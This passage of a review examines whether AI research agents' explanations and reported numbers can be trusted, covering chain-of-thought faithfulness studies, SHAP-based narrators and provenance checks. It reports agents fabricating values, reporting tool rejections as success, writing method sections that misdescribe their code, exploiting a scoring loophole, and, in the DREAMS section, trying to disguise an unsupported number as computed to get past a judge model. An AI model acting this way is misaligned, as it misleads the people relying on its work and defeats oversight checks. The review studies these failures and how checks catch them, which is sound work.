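LLM-AutoSciLab recovered 35.1% of the rate laws, compared with 31.6% for the best conventional method, but this comparison may not be fair. The percentages correspond to 20 of 57 tasks for LLM-AutoSciLab and 12 of 38 for the conventional method, which seems to have been tested on only three of the 21 hardest tasks. On the easy and medium tasks, the conventional method did slightly better, recovering 12 of 35 rate laws against 11 of 36.

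Testing a formula on new data doesn't always expose a wrong structure. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) made small changes to familiar laws, so that drag, for example, grew with speed to the power of 1.6 instead of in direct proportion. In all five drag runs, the agent's formula predicted unseen motion well enough to pass the prediction test, but only one run found the right law. In another run, the agent fitted an exponent of about 1.54 but still reported ordinary linear drag because that was simpler. With an altered law of gravity, four of five runs found the right law but only one passed the prediction test, perhaps because small errors built up over several orbits. Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials, so these examples don't establish how often each outcome occurs.

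In 360 of 717 runs in *Unsatz* (2026), the agent fitted a named law at some point but finished with a program that matched no named law. Giving up a textbook law is a sensible response to a bad fit, but the replacement may also be wrong.

### Finding the law and finding the mechanism

A team at Tsinghua University has measured the gap between a correct formula and a correct mechanism more directly. *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced), describes two projects by the team. The first, SRHarness, is software that helps an agent search for formulas by giving it standard tools and a lasting record of each candidate and its evidence. With a DeepSeek model, SRHarness recovered 93.7% of the formulas on one benchmark. It recovered 73.0% when the team removed the scientific background and the meanings of the variables, so some of the earlier success probably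 came from recognising the problem. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the same DeepSeek model, recovered 20.7% without that information.

In the second project, MechBench, agents must also give the mechanism behind the formula. For example, Kepler's laws describe how planets move, and Newton's theory of gravity explains why. The team created 512 problems, with a core set of 80, by taking 16 families of real mechanisms from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science and altering them so that agents couldn't just recall the answer from a textbook. To grade a proposed mechanism, the team checks whether it gives the right value for a hidden quantity that the formula alone can't determine, such as a planet's acceleration towards its star.

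The table gives the results for two OpenAI models on the core set.

| Result | GPT-5.6-sol | GPT-6-Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Found the correct law | 35.0% | 72.5% |
| Found the correct mechanism | 13.8% | 47.5% |
| Had a wrong mechanism when the law was correct | 64.3% | 43.1% |

When given the correct law, GPT-5.6-sol found the mechanism in 45% of the core problems, so much, but not all, of its difficulty lay in finding the law. GPT-6-Astra did much better on every measure, which is some of the clearest evidence that newer models are improving at mechanisms as well as at answers. But it still got the mechanism wrong in 25 of the 58 problems for which it found the right law. On problems with five changes to the original mechanism, it recovered half the laws but only one in eight of the mechanisms.

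The team had screened out problems for which it could find another plausible mechanism that produced the same observations. A lack of evidence is therefore unlikely to explain most of these failures, although it would explain a failure in the case of the object circling at one distance.

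## Does the written rationale match what produced the answer?

The experiments with hidden rules test an explanation against the system it describes. To find out whether the explanation is also faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the model's answer, researchers have to experiment on the model.

### Editing the reasoning and rerunning the model

In the basic experiment, a researcher edits some of the text the model worked from in a finished run, then has the model answer again. If the answer changes, it depended on what the researcher edited.

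Suppose the invented agent's reasoning contains the two barriers and the sentence "trifluoromethyl withdraws electrons from the metal", and the agent then recommends catalyst B. The researcher changes "withdraws electrons from" to "donates electrons to" and reruns the last step. The agent still recommends B. The researcher then restores the sentence and swaps the two barriers, and the agent recommends A. The recommendation evidently depends on the barriers, so it would be unfaithful to report that the agent chose B for its electronic properties. The researcher should also try a harmless rewording, such as "pulls electrons away from", because any edit might disturb the model a little.

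A model that ignores an altered sentence in its reasoning may have detected the error or recovered the right fact from elsewhere in its context. Even if it follows an inserted error, it might have given its original answer without any reasoning. Researchers therefore usually combine several edits, such as removing the reasoning, replacing it with reasoning from another problem, altering a single claim in it, or altering the question.

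### Functional groups that aren't there

Chemistry suits this kind of experiment because a program can check many of a model's statements against the molecule. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, by Li, Ren and colleagues (2026; a different group from the developers of OmniScientist), checked four models that write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Three are chemistry models (Chem-R, ChemDFM-R and ether-0), and the fourth is a small general model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The 12 tasks included designing a molecule from a description, describing a given molecule, and working out what starting materials would make a product.

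The team focused on functional groups, small sets of atoms such as a carboxylic acid that give a molecule characteristic behaviour. A program extracted each functional group named in the reasoning and counted it as fabricated only if it was missing from the structures in the question, the model's answer and, where the task had one, the correct answer. Under this strict definition, a model that planned a wrong molecule and described it accurately would not be fabricating anything.

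When Chem-R designed molecules from descriptions, 35% of its reasoning traces named at least one fabricated group. In one trace, the model discussed nitrogen atoms and then gave exactly the right molecule, which contains no nitrogen. Of its answers, 41% were exactly right, and nearly a third of those came with at least one fabricated group. The published percentages imply a share of about 37% among wrong answers, so a correct answer is very weak evidence that the reasoning beside it is true. Even the most accurate of the four models fabricated about one in seven of the groups it named.

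The program recognises only a fixed list of groups and phrasings. A chemist among the researchers confirmed 249 of 257 extracted claims, but nobody counted the claims the program missed. The rates therefore apply only to explicit statements that a program can check, such as whether a molecule contains an amide, and not to explanations such as crowding raising a barrier.

### Words, drafts and questions

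Li and colleagues then took Chem-R's correct answers on three tasks, replaced the functional groups named in the reasoning with wrong ones, and had the model answer again. Only 7% of the answers became wrong. When they replaced the names with synonyms instead, 2.3% became wrong. They describe the two figures as close, but with nearly 5,000 answers the difference is too large to be chance, so the wrong names had a small effect on the answers.

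For 669 of the answers, the team could make the same kind of edit to the reasoning and to the question. Wrong functional groups in the reasoning spoiled 34 answers (5.1%), while wrong groups in the question spoiled 276 (41.3%). A changed question should change the answer because it describes a different molecule, but the comparison shows that the model took its information about functional groups mostly from the question rather than from its own reasoning. Across three models and two sets of tasks, edits to the reasoning spoiled 1–11% of answers, and edits to the question spoiled 16–78%.

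If the reasoning merely repeated the question, the model could fall back on the original wording. The researchers therefore separated groups the model had copied from the question from those it had worked out itself. Altering either kind barely changed the probability of the correct answer.

Replacing Chem-R's whole reasoning trace with one from another problem changed about 30% of its correct answers. The reasoning therefore affected some of the answers, and the functional-group names could account for only a small part of that effect.

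Draft structures accounted for part of the rest. Chemists often write molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a line of text (ethanol is CCO), and Chem-R tends to write pieces of SMILES as it reasons. When the reasoning behind a correct answer contained such a draft, replacing the draft with a valid but wrong structure made the answer wrong 11.4% of the time, twice as often as changing the group names did. The rate was almost the same, 11.5%, in traces with only partial drafts, which suggests that the model wasn't simply writing its full answer early and then copying it.

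ChemDFM-R, by contrast, drafted SMILES in only 8% of the traces that led to correct answers, and corrupting those drafts spoiled 7.3%. Measurements of which words most affected its answer pointed to descriptions of the molecule's core, position numbers and pieces of chemical names. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not edit those words to see whether the answer changed. Even so, a faithfulness test based on how one model works could miss what another model uses.

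### Neither a deduction nor wholly after the fact

Li and colleagues conclude that this text is a scratchpad, neither a faithful deduction nor entirely a post-hoc rationale. In a faithful deduction, a false statement about a functional group should usually lead to a wrong answer, and altering a true one should change the answer, but neither happened often. Replacing the whole trace did cause harm, which it should not have done if the model had written all of it after settling on an answer. Similarly, a half-drawn structure on a student's rough paper may have helped with the answer while the sentences around it did not.

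Nearly nine in ten of Chem-R's answers did not change when its scratchpad was corrupted, which suggests that the scratchpad's influence was limited. The models are also fairly small, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, and used no tools. A research agent's trace contains computed results as well as reasoning, and the study did not measure how much the agent's final answer depends on each.

The readable sentences mattered least, which is awkward for someone reading a report. Li and colleagues suggest treating such reasoning as a report and checking the claims that can be checked. The updated version of a review, *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2025), sets a similar standard. It reserves the term "mechanistic understanding" for systems that can propose or distinguish between plausible mechanisms under controlled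 conditions. A fluent rationale or a correct product is not enough. The review also warns that a longer trace doesn't show faithful reasoning. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the model that reasoned at greatest length had the highest fabrication score.

### Training a model to stop inventing groups

Chem-R's developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. Two traces that reach the same answer get the same reward, even if one is full of invented chemistry. Chem-R's base model fabricated 34.7% of the groups it named. Training on worked chemistry examples reduced this to 22.1%, and rewarding correct answers left it at 22.6%.

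Li and colleagues continued the training on 80,000 examples with a different reward, which credited a correct answer only if the reasoning contained no fabricated group. They also added a bonus for naming groups that were actually present, capped so that the model couldn't increase its reward by repeating them. The resulting model, Chem-R-Faithful, fabricated 4.3% of the groups it named and did as well as before on the tasks.

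This improves accuracy, but the name "Faithful" is questionable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that became wrong after each edit, counting only answers whose reasoning contained a draft structure.

| Edit to the reasoning | Chem-R | Chem-R-Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong functional-group names | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Wrong draft structure | 11.4 | 31.9 |
| Wrong draft structure, partial drafts only | 11.5 | 34.6 |

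After the training, the statements about functional groups were more often true but had less influence on the answer. The comparison is rough because the two models' sets of answers differ, but it suggests that the training made the prose more accurate without making the answer depend on it. A possible reason, which Li and colleagues noticed, is that the new model wrote its complete answer somewhere in the reasoning 22% of the time, up from 14%. Once a model has written a full structure, it can name the groups correctly by reading them off, so these statements describe an answer it has already reached.

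The experiment was a single training run on one family of models, and the same program supplied the reward and the final scores. The model may therefore have learned partly to avoid phrasings that the program detects. A similar reward for mechanism claims would need a program that can check whether a mechanism is true, which is much harder than finding an amide.

### Answers that are readable before the reasoning starts

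Editing text is an indirect way to find out when a model's answer is fixed. Some researchers instead examine the model's internal state, the long lists of numbers it computes at each word. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked whether they could detect the final answer in these numbers before the model had written any reasoning.

The researchers tested five small models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, on four kinds of two-choice question. The models had to decide whether a statement contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and whether some behaviour was socially acceptable (from a dataset called Social Chemistry, which is unrelated to chemistry). Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded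 the model's internal state at the final colon.

From 500 training questions per task, they averaged the states that preceded a "yes" answer and those that preceded a "no", and took the difference:

w = mean(states before "yes") − mean(states before "no")

For each of 500 new questions, they measured how closely the model's state pointed in the direction w. The table shows how well this predicted the model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The score, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

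| Type of question | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logic | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

For anachronisms and social behaviour, but not for logic, the answer was almost perfectly readable before the reasoning began. Cox and colleagues point out that reasoning helps most on logic questions, so the models probably work out those answers as they write. That may be right, but the results for individual models don't fit it well. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on logic, going from 65.4% to 89.6% correct, yet its logic answers were the most readable in advance. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its logic answers were the least readable. Some of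 the low readability scores may reflect weak models answering erratically.

An answer that can be read from a model's internal state may not be settled, because the state could contain some feature of the question, such as a mention of aeroplanes in a sentence about Napoleon, that leads to the answer only through the reasoning. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of correct answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B on sports, at 52%. When they substituted misleading reasoning, more than half of the anachronism answers changed in every model. The models didn't need reasoning to answer those questions, but they followed bad reasoning when given it. The second edit alone would have suggested that the reasoning was essential.

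In the other check, the researchers added a multiple of w to the model's internal state while it was writing. This reversed the answer often, and more often than an equally large change in an unrelated direction did. The reasoning sometimes changed to support the new answer. One model, pushed towards calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

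Because the push continued right up to the final answer, Cox and colleagues acknowledge that it may have directly affected the choice of the last word instead of changing an earlier decision. When they tried the method on a model trained specifically to reason, they could still read its answers in advance to some extent but had little success in changing them. The result is good evidence that small models sometimes settle easy questions before reasoning, but it doesn't show that a strong model does the same on a hard chemistry problem.

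### Explaining an answer that is already on the page

A research agent can write a post-hoc rationale without having predicted the answer, because the computed barriers are already in its context when it drafts the discussion.

Developers often ask models for something similar when they make training data, giving a model a question and its answer and asking for the reasoning in between. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly the visible answer shapes that reasoning. One measure counts words that the reasoning shares with the answer but not with the question. Another compares the model's uncertainty about each next word with and without the answer in view:

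dependence on the answer = average of (uncertainty without the answer − uncertainty with it)

If seeing the answer makes every next word of the rationale much easier to predict, the answer is influencing the rationale, even if none of the answer's words appear in it.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the shared words but increased the dependence. Peng and colleagues compare this to being told not to think of something, since avoiding an answer requires keeping track of it, but they didn't test whether this was the cause. Reasoning improved on all their measures when the model first wrote an abstract outline, with steps such as "calculate the ratio" and no values, and then filled it in.

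The questions came from general chatbot conversations, and the main measurements used one small Qwen model. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that prompting an agent not to rationalise will fix the problem, because the text may look more independent of the answer without being so.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

In some chemistry systems, a conventional machine-learning model predicts a property such as solubility, and a separate language model then writes an explanation of the prediction. A researcher can compute which features affected the prediction and compare them with the written explanation.

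The usual method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides the difference between one prediction and the predictor's average prediction among the features. Suppose an invented predictor uses just two features of a molecule, whether it has an OH group and whether it has a long carbon chain. It predicts log S, the base-10 logarithm of solubility in moles per litre, so a rise of 1 means ten times more soluble. For a molecule with both features, its predictions depend on how much information it receives:

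| Features supplied | Predicted log S |
|---|---|
| Neither | −3.0 |
| OH group only | −2.0 |
| Long chain only | −4.0 |
| Both | −3.4 |

If the OH group comes first, it adds 1.0 and the chain then takes away 1.4. If the chain comes first, it takes away 1.0 and the OH group then adds 0.6. SHAP averages over the two orders, which gives +0.8 for the OH group and −1.2 for the chain. The contributions add up to the prediction:

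−3.0 + 0.8 − 1.2 = −3.4

The +0.8 is the OH group's contribution to the predictor's output, which may or may not match the group's real chemical effect. If the molecules with OH groups in the training data also happened to be smaller, the SHAP value might include part of the effect of size, even though it accurately describes the predictor's arithmetic.

### From feature scores to a chemical story

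Wellawatte and Schwaller (2023), in *Extracting human interpretable structure-property relationships in chemistry*, first combined these scores with a language model and the chemical literature. Their system, XpertAI, trains a predictor on the user's data and finds the features with the largest average SHAP values. It can also use LIME, a related method. It then searches a set of papers for relevant passages and gives everything to GPT-4, which writes an explanation with citations. Alampara and colleagues list three tasks for the language model, the last of which includes hypothesising why the relationships exist, a step for which SHAP provides no evidence.

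In the solubility example, the predictor learned from 9,982 molecules. The leading features were an atom on the boundary between an aromatic ring and the rest of the molecule, two heteroatoms (atoms other than carbon and hydrogen) bonded to each other, and an atom with three heteroatom neighbours. In the 2023 explanation, the boundary atom affects solubility through polarity and hydrogen bonding with water. The peer-reviewed version, *Human interpretable structure-property relationships in chemistry* (Wellawatte and Schwaller, 2025), used a newer GPT-4 model and more papers. Its explanation of the same three features added molecular planarity, symmetry and electronic distribution. All of these can affect solubility, but the boundary atom could also be a marker for molecular size or the number of rings, because most molecules with something attached to an aromatic ring have one.

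Wellawatte and Schwaller call the explanations hypotheses, which is fair. They also measured what they call precision by generating each explanation five times and checking whether the runs agreed on the direction of a feature's effect. If a feature raises solubility according to four runs and lowers it according to one, the score is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. The score measures consistency, not truth, because five runs that make the same mistake still score 1.

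Their most useful case is a failure to predict the upper flammability limit (the richest mixture of vapour and air that will still burn). They had data on only 79 compounds, and the predictor was poor. XpertAI still produced a complete explanation based on molecular symmetry and dipole moment, although its text included a caveat that the supplied papers did not discuss the dipole moment. Five graduate chemists rated the explanation below ChatGPT's general answer on everything except how specific it was to the data. Wellawatte and Schwaller conclude that the explanation was flawed because the predictor may have learned correlations that aren't causal. In the 2025 paper, they say they chose this case as a negative example, but the 2023 preprint presented it as an ordinary case study.

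### A narrative about a predictor that has learned nothing

*DISSOLVR* (Ramani, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer solubility predictor with a more elaborate explanation process. A large collection of decision trees makes the prediction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro explains it in six stages. Gemini describes the molecules, interprets the SHAP values, examines the trees' decisions, writes an explanation, checks it and shortens it. It doesn't see the predicted solubility until the third stage, so that it can't begin by justifying the answer. This safeguard is only partial. SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so the second stage already reveals whether the prediction is high or low.

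To test whether the narrator was using this evidence or just relying on general chemistry, the team gave it 30 cases twice, once with evidence from the trained predictor and once with evidence from a randomly initialised copy that had learned nothing about solubility. A judge model then scored how closely each pair of explanations agreed, from 1 to 5.

| Aspect of the explanation | Mean agreement |
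|---|---|
| Conclusion | 1.37 |
| Reasoning | 1.53 |
| Causes named | 1.90 |
| Points covered | 2.53 |
| Mean of these four | 1.83 |

The low scores show that the narrator's explanations depend on its inputs, which matters because a narrator that gave the same explanation for both predictors would be useless. Ramani and colleagues go further and take the scores as proof that the narrator is strictly faithful to the predictor's evidence. But some disagreement was guaranteed. The narrator also receives the predicted solubility, so if one prediction is "moderately soluble" and the other "highly insoluble", the conclusions will differ even if nothing else affects the explanations. The instructions for the checking stage also call for explanations specific enough that one based on an untrained model "would differ substantially in content". The team reports no score for two explanations of the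 same trained predictor, which would show how much agreement to expect when nothing has changed.

More importantly, the test can't show that the features cause solubility. A narrator could describe a predictor's SHAP values perfectly even if the predictor had learned misleading patterns from its data. In the extreme case of the random copy, the SHAP values had no chemical meaning, yet the narrator still produced explanations with conclusions and causes for the judge to compare. If a language model can write a causal story about a predictor that has learned no chemistry, such a story is very weak evidence that a predictor has learned any. The team could have measured how weak by asking chemists to rate both sets of explanations without telling them which was which.

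In the published example, the narrator adds chemistry that isn't in its evidence. DISSOLVR predicted a log S of −1.04 for bezafibrate, a drug that lowers blood lipids, in an alcohol at 323 K. The measured value is −1.14. The narrator's explanation attributes an energetic penalty of −0.1845 to the drug's bulky, rigid rings, for opening a cavity in the solvent. That figure is the SHAP value of an index of how complicated the molecule's structural diagram is. No part of the system calculated the energy of a cavity. The checking stage had instructions to flag anything that came from the language model's own knowledge, but it reported no unsupported claims.

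The narrator also described a "tug-of-war" between temperature, which favours dissolving, and the drug's structure, which hinders it. This matches the published totals, in which the temperature-related features contribute +0.2922, the drug −0.2736, the solvent −0.0594 and the interaction between them +0.0024. But these add up to only −0.038, so the prediction was almost exactly the predictor's average and there was hardly any overall difference to explain. A shift of that size changes the solubility by about 8%, while measurements from different laboratories typically disagree by a factor of four or more.

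In a survey, 22 chemists rated the explanations' quality 3.75 out of 5 on average, and their agreement with the predictions rose from 3.58 to 3.75 after they read the explanations. Before getting any help, they had placed 17.9% of the solubilities in the correct one of five ranges, slightly worse than guessing. They could therefore judge whether an explanation was coherent but had little independent basis for judging whether it was right. The team also appears to have chosen seven of the 15 predictions because they were wrong by more than a factor of ten. Useful explanations would have raised trust in the accurate predictions and lowered it in the bad ones, but the published averages don't show whether that happened.

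## Tracing every reported number to a calculation

A reader needs to know that the reported numbers are real before judging whether an explanation of them is right. Some agents in Crucible submitted energies they had partly or wholly guessed, in the same format as computed ones. Provenance, the record linking a reported value to the calculation or measurement that produced it, is meant to prevent this. Several recent systems build this record while the agent works and block any number that lacks one.

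DREAMS, a research agent for materials simulation developed at the University of Michigan, has one of the best-documented chains from calculation to reported number. *DREAMS* (2025), a preprint since revised, describes a supervisor agent that plans each study and two worker agents. One worker prepares and analyses DFT calculations, and the other runs them on a computing cluster.

### Five ways a number went wrong

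*Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness*, the developers' project page at the University of Michigan, lists five failures that kept recurring in an early version of the agent without safeguards. The agent wrote down final results that no tool had produced, invented values for later steps to use, worked out numbers in its own text instead of calling a tool, and reused earlier results that were no longer valid. It also sometimes reported success when a tool had rejected something.

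Searching the trace for each reported number would miss some of these. Suppose the hypothetical catalyst agent computes a barrier of 18.2 kcal/mol for A, then finds a more stable shape of the starting complex and computes a new barrier, but reports the old one. A program that only looked for the number in the trace would find 18.2, because a real calculation produced it.

On the project page, the developers described their checks against these failures as in development and not part of the published paper. The revised preprint includes the checks and tests of how well they work. The developers still leave the choice of judge model and the best combination of checks for future work.

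### The path of one value

The simplest published example is the lattice constant of lithium, the edge length of the small cube that repeats throughout the crystal. DREAMS computes the crystal's energy at several edge lengths, fits a curve to the results and finds the length with the lowest energy, which is 3.455 ångströms (Å), or 0.3455 nanometres.

Before a tool runs, the agent has to fill in two text fields. In one, it names the study that the call belongs to, such as a preliminary test or the final calculation. In the other, it explains why it chose each setting. The developers have also listed the sensitive settings, which can change the answer. One is the energy cutoff, which controls how finely the calculation describes the electrons. In a final calculation, the agent must cite the earlier result that each sensitive setting came from.

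Code then confirms that the cited result exists and that its value equals the one the agent wants to use, a comparison that persuasive wording can't affect. A judge model then reads the context and reasons and decides whether the source makes sense. If the agent cited a test of a different setting that happened to give the same number, the code would find a match, but the judge should reject the source. For some tools, the judge also considers all the settings together, for example to check that energies the agent plans to subtract come from comparable calculations.

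The tool runs only if the call passes. DREAMS then stores the output as an artifact, a permanent record of the value, the tool, its settings, the context and the reasons, and gives it an eight-character reference. Only a tool call can create an artifact, so the agent has no reference to cite for a number it made up. Each artifact also links to its parents, the earlier artifacts it drew on. The links from the lithium result lead back through the energies and the tests of the settings to the initial crystal structure.

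The agent must attach a reference to each numerical claim in its report. For a lattice constant of 3.455, code compares the number in the report with the number in the referenced artifact, and a further check tests whether the artifact is the right kind of source for a lattice constant. The judge model then follows the artifact's parent links and reviews every setting in every contributing call. The supervisor must also name in advance the quantities that a report must contain, so a worker can't quietly drop an inconvenient one.

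Similar records work for laboratory measurements. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes a notebook, shared by people and agents, that links stored values to the raw file. An independent recalculation from the raw files confirmed 44 of 46 values to high precision. The other two depended on how the analysis divided up the data, and the recalculation matched them only to within about a factor of ten. A value can still depend on such choices even when the record of where it came from is complete.

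### How an agent tried to get round the checks

A longer study was a harder test of the DREAMS checks. The agent had to find where a carbon monoxide (CO) molecule binds most strongly to a platinum surface by computing the energy difference between two sites, one on top of a single platinum atom and the other in the hollow between three.

The agent first tried energy cutoffs from 40 to 80 rydbergs (a unit of energy) to find one high enough that raising it further would hardly change the result. The calculated energies were still changing at 80, so the tool recommended no value. The agent wanted to use 80 anyway, so it entered 80 into the calculator tool with the formula "x0", which returns its input unchanged and would have made the chosen number look computed. The judge model rejected this. The agent then asked itself whether the tool could detect mathematical identity or only identical text,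 and tried "x0 × 1.0". The judge rejected that too, calling it "value laundering".

The supervisor then kept 80 as a provisional value and continued with other tests. When one of those tests reached the report stage, the judge warned that nobody had established the cutoff. The agent ran a new series from 85 to 100 Ry, settled on 95 and repeated the tests that depended on it. The checks stopped the agent from reporting a tool's refusal as success, which is one of the failures on the developers' list.

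The judge was less consistent about the empty space above the surface, which the agent had set to 12 Å without testing it. When the agent set up the final calculations, the judge accepted its argument that earlier tests had used the same value. At the report stage, when the judge could see the whole chain, it rejected the value. The agent then ran the missing test, which showed that 12 Å was enough and that 10 Å would have been too.

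The supervisor can also overrule a warning, as it did when some calculations in a comparison used different settings for reaching a stable solution. Its written reason was that those settings affect whether a calculation finishes but not the final energy. That is generally true, and the energies agreed closely, but the supervisor did not rerun the calculations with matching settings to check. The record keeps both the warning and the reason, so readers can judge the decision themselves.

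The final difference was 0.1078 electronvolts (eV), or about 2.5 kcal/mol, and a human expert got 0.108. DREAMS also came within 0.2% of the expert's value without the checks, although only 81% of the essential steps had succeeded. In one run, three of the four calculations failed when the agent tested the thickness of the platinum and the space above it. The agent called the settings of the fourth "reasonable" and continued. The developers explain that errors in the separate energies partly cancelled in the subtraction. An accurate result was therefore poor evidence that the agent had done the work properly.

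The checks required many more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). On the platinum task, the guarded version used about 24 million, compared with 1.8 million for the unguarded one. On the lithium task, both versions gave the same lattice constant, so the extra tokens produced a verified record but did not improve the answer.

### How often the judge is right

Exact matching needs little testing, but a judge model can make mistakes, so the developers built 145 test cases based on real runs. In 62 of them the agent's tool call was legitimate. The other 83 were fakes, each with one planted defect, such as a source of the wrong physical kind or a laundered value. Five Claude models judged every case three times, and the majority verdict counted. Warnings and outright rejections both counted as flags.

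The table shows results for four of the models. The last column is a calculation of how often a flag would be right if 5% of claims in real use were fake.

| Judge model | Fakes approved (of 83) | Legitimate cases flagged (of 62) | Correct flags if 5% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3 | 1 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 2 | 61% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 8 | 27% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 10 | 24% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. If a fraction f of claims are fake, and the judge flags a fraction c of the fakes and a fraction e of the legitimate claims, then

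share of flags that are correct = f × c / [f × c + (1 − f) × e]

For Fable 5, c is 80/83 and e is 1/62, so

0.05 × 0.964 / (0.05 × 0.964 + 0.95 × 0.016) ≈ 0.76

If 50 of 1,000 claims were fake, Fable 5 would catch about 48 and wrongly flag about 15 legitimate claims. Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 49 but wrongly flag about 153. In the developers' test, 89% of Sonnet 4.6's flags were correct because more than half the cases were fake. In ordinary use, where fakes are presumably much rarer, most of its flags would be false alarms.

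Sonnet 4.6 could still be the better choice when missing a fake would do serious harm, since it approved only one fake. But in DREAMS, each false alarm can send the agent back to run more calculations, and people who see many false alarms may start to ignore them.

The 76% is also uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm in 62 cases. The 95% Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.3% to 8.6%. At the upper end, only about 37% of Fable 5's flags would be correct.

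More seriously, the developers tuned the judge's rules on the same set of cases. They kept a wording change only if it fixed the intended cases without breaking others, and they read disagreements by hand, sometimes concluding that the case itself was wrong. The rules worked on several models, which is some evidence that they aren't specific to one model. But the scores probably overstate how well the judge would do on new kinds of fake. DREAMS uses Opus 4.8 as its judge, so the 61% row is closest to the system as built.

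### Chain-of-Evidence and an audit of 75 papers

DREAMS traces numbers, but a paper also makes claims about earlier research and about its own methods. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, propose a broader standard called Chain-of-Evidence, which requires every claim to lead back to a recorded source. They define four types of claim:

- A citation claim needs a real publication whose content matches the description of it.
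- A numerical claim needs a recorded output, such as a line in an experiment's log.
- A methodological claim needs code that does what the text describes.
- A conclusion claim, such as "outperforms the baseline by 5%", needs to follow from supporting claims by reasoning that someone can check.

ScientistOne, their research agent, applies the standard while it writes. It first writes a plain narrative in which every factual statement has a tag pointing to a log line, a score, a reference or other evidence. Code checks that each tag points to something that exists and that the main score matches the selected run. A critic model then looks for problems that code can't find, such as exaggerated claims and unfair comparisons, and another step rewrites or removes the faulty statements. These steps repeat until the text passes or stops improving.

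ScientistOne writes the paper itself only after this step. A model can change a statement's meaning by rephrasing it, so a separate verifier checks the finished draft against the evidence again. The system corrects or deletes any statement that fails and removes the tags.

Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with four other research agents on five problems in computer systems, such as scheduling database transactions. Each agent wrote three papers per problem, for 75 papers in all. The audit checked whether the reported score could be reproduced, whether the code broke the rules of the task, whether the references existed, and whether the method section matched the code. The score check excluded one problem because its scores depend on the hardware.

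| System | Score reproduced | Task rules broken | References not found | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

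Nearly all of DeepScientist's scores were reproducible, but a fifth of its references didn't exist and two thirds of its method sections didn't match its code. Readers who confirmed the numbers would have learned little about whether the rest of the paper was accurate.

Some wrong numbers were real results from a different experiment or calculation. One AI Scientist-v2 paper reported a score of 25.39, which came from a side experiment in the same run. The solution it submitted had scored 22.79. As with a stale barrier, the number was in the records but didn't belong to the result in the paper.

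In another case, AutoResearchClaw reported a score of 3,311, and Meng and colleagues got 3,214 when they ran the code, a difference of about 3%. The paper credited the score to an algorithm called STAR, which supposedly stored conflicts between transactions in a compact form and used a quick estimate of their cost, but the code did neither. The number was nearly correct, but the account of how the agent had obtained it was false. A reader could discover this by reading the code, but could not check a claim about why one catalyst is faster in the same way.

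For ScientistOne alone, the researchers also traced 639 numerical claims to individual log lines, and 627 matched. Most of the 12 failures were errors by the checking program, such as treating a graphics card's memory size as an experimental result. The check allowed a 5% difference, which would be too loose for many chemical comparisons. If A's barrier of 18.2 kcal/mol fell by 5% and B's barrier of 16.8 rose by 5%, they would become 17.3 and 17.6, and A would have the lower barrier instead of B.

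The comparison favours ScientistOne somewhat, since its developers ran the audit and had designed the system to meet the standard. They also had to adapt the other agents to tasks they weren't built for, and they attribute most of AI Scientist-v2's rule violations to this mismatch. The audit also missed some problems. One of ScientistOne's solutions exploited a loophole in the scoring, but only one of five judge votes flagged it, so the table lists it as clean.

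None of the four claim types is a causal explanation. "B's barrier is 1.4 kcal/mol lower than A's" is a conclusion that follows from two numbers, but those numbers don't establish that the barrier is lower "because trifluoromethyl withdraws electrons." Meng and colleagues say their list isn't exhaustive and covers claims that current tools can check. They leave checking conclusions, and reasoning about why a solution works, to future research. They also haven't tested the standard in materials science.

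### Rerunning the code and grading the conclusions

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ReAgent, an auditing system that both reads and runs an agent's code. The researchers started with 188 code repositories from one research agent and excluded 92 that lacked the data or files needed for a fair check. They audited the remaining 96 by hand and compared ReAgent's verdicts with their own.

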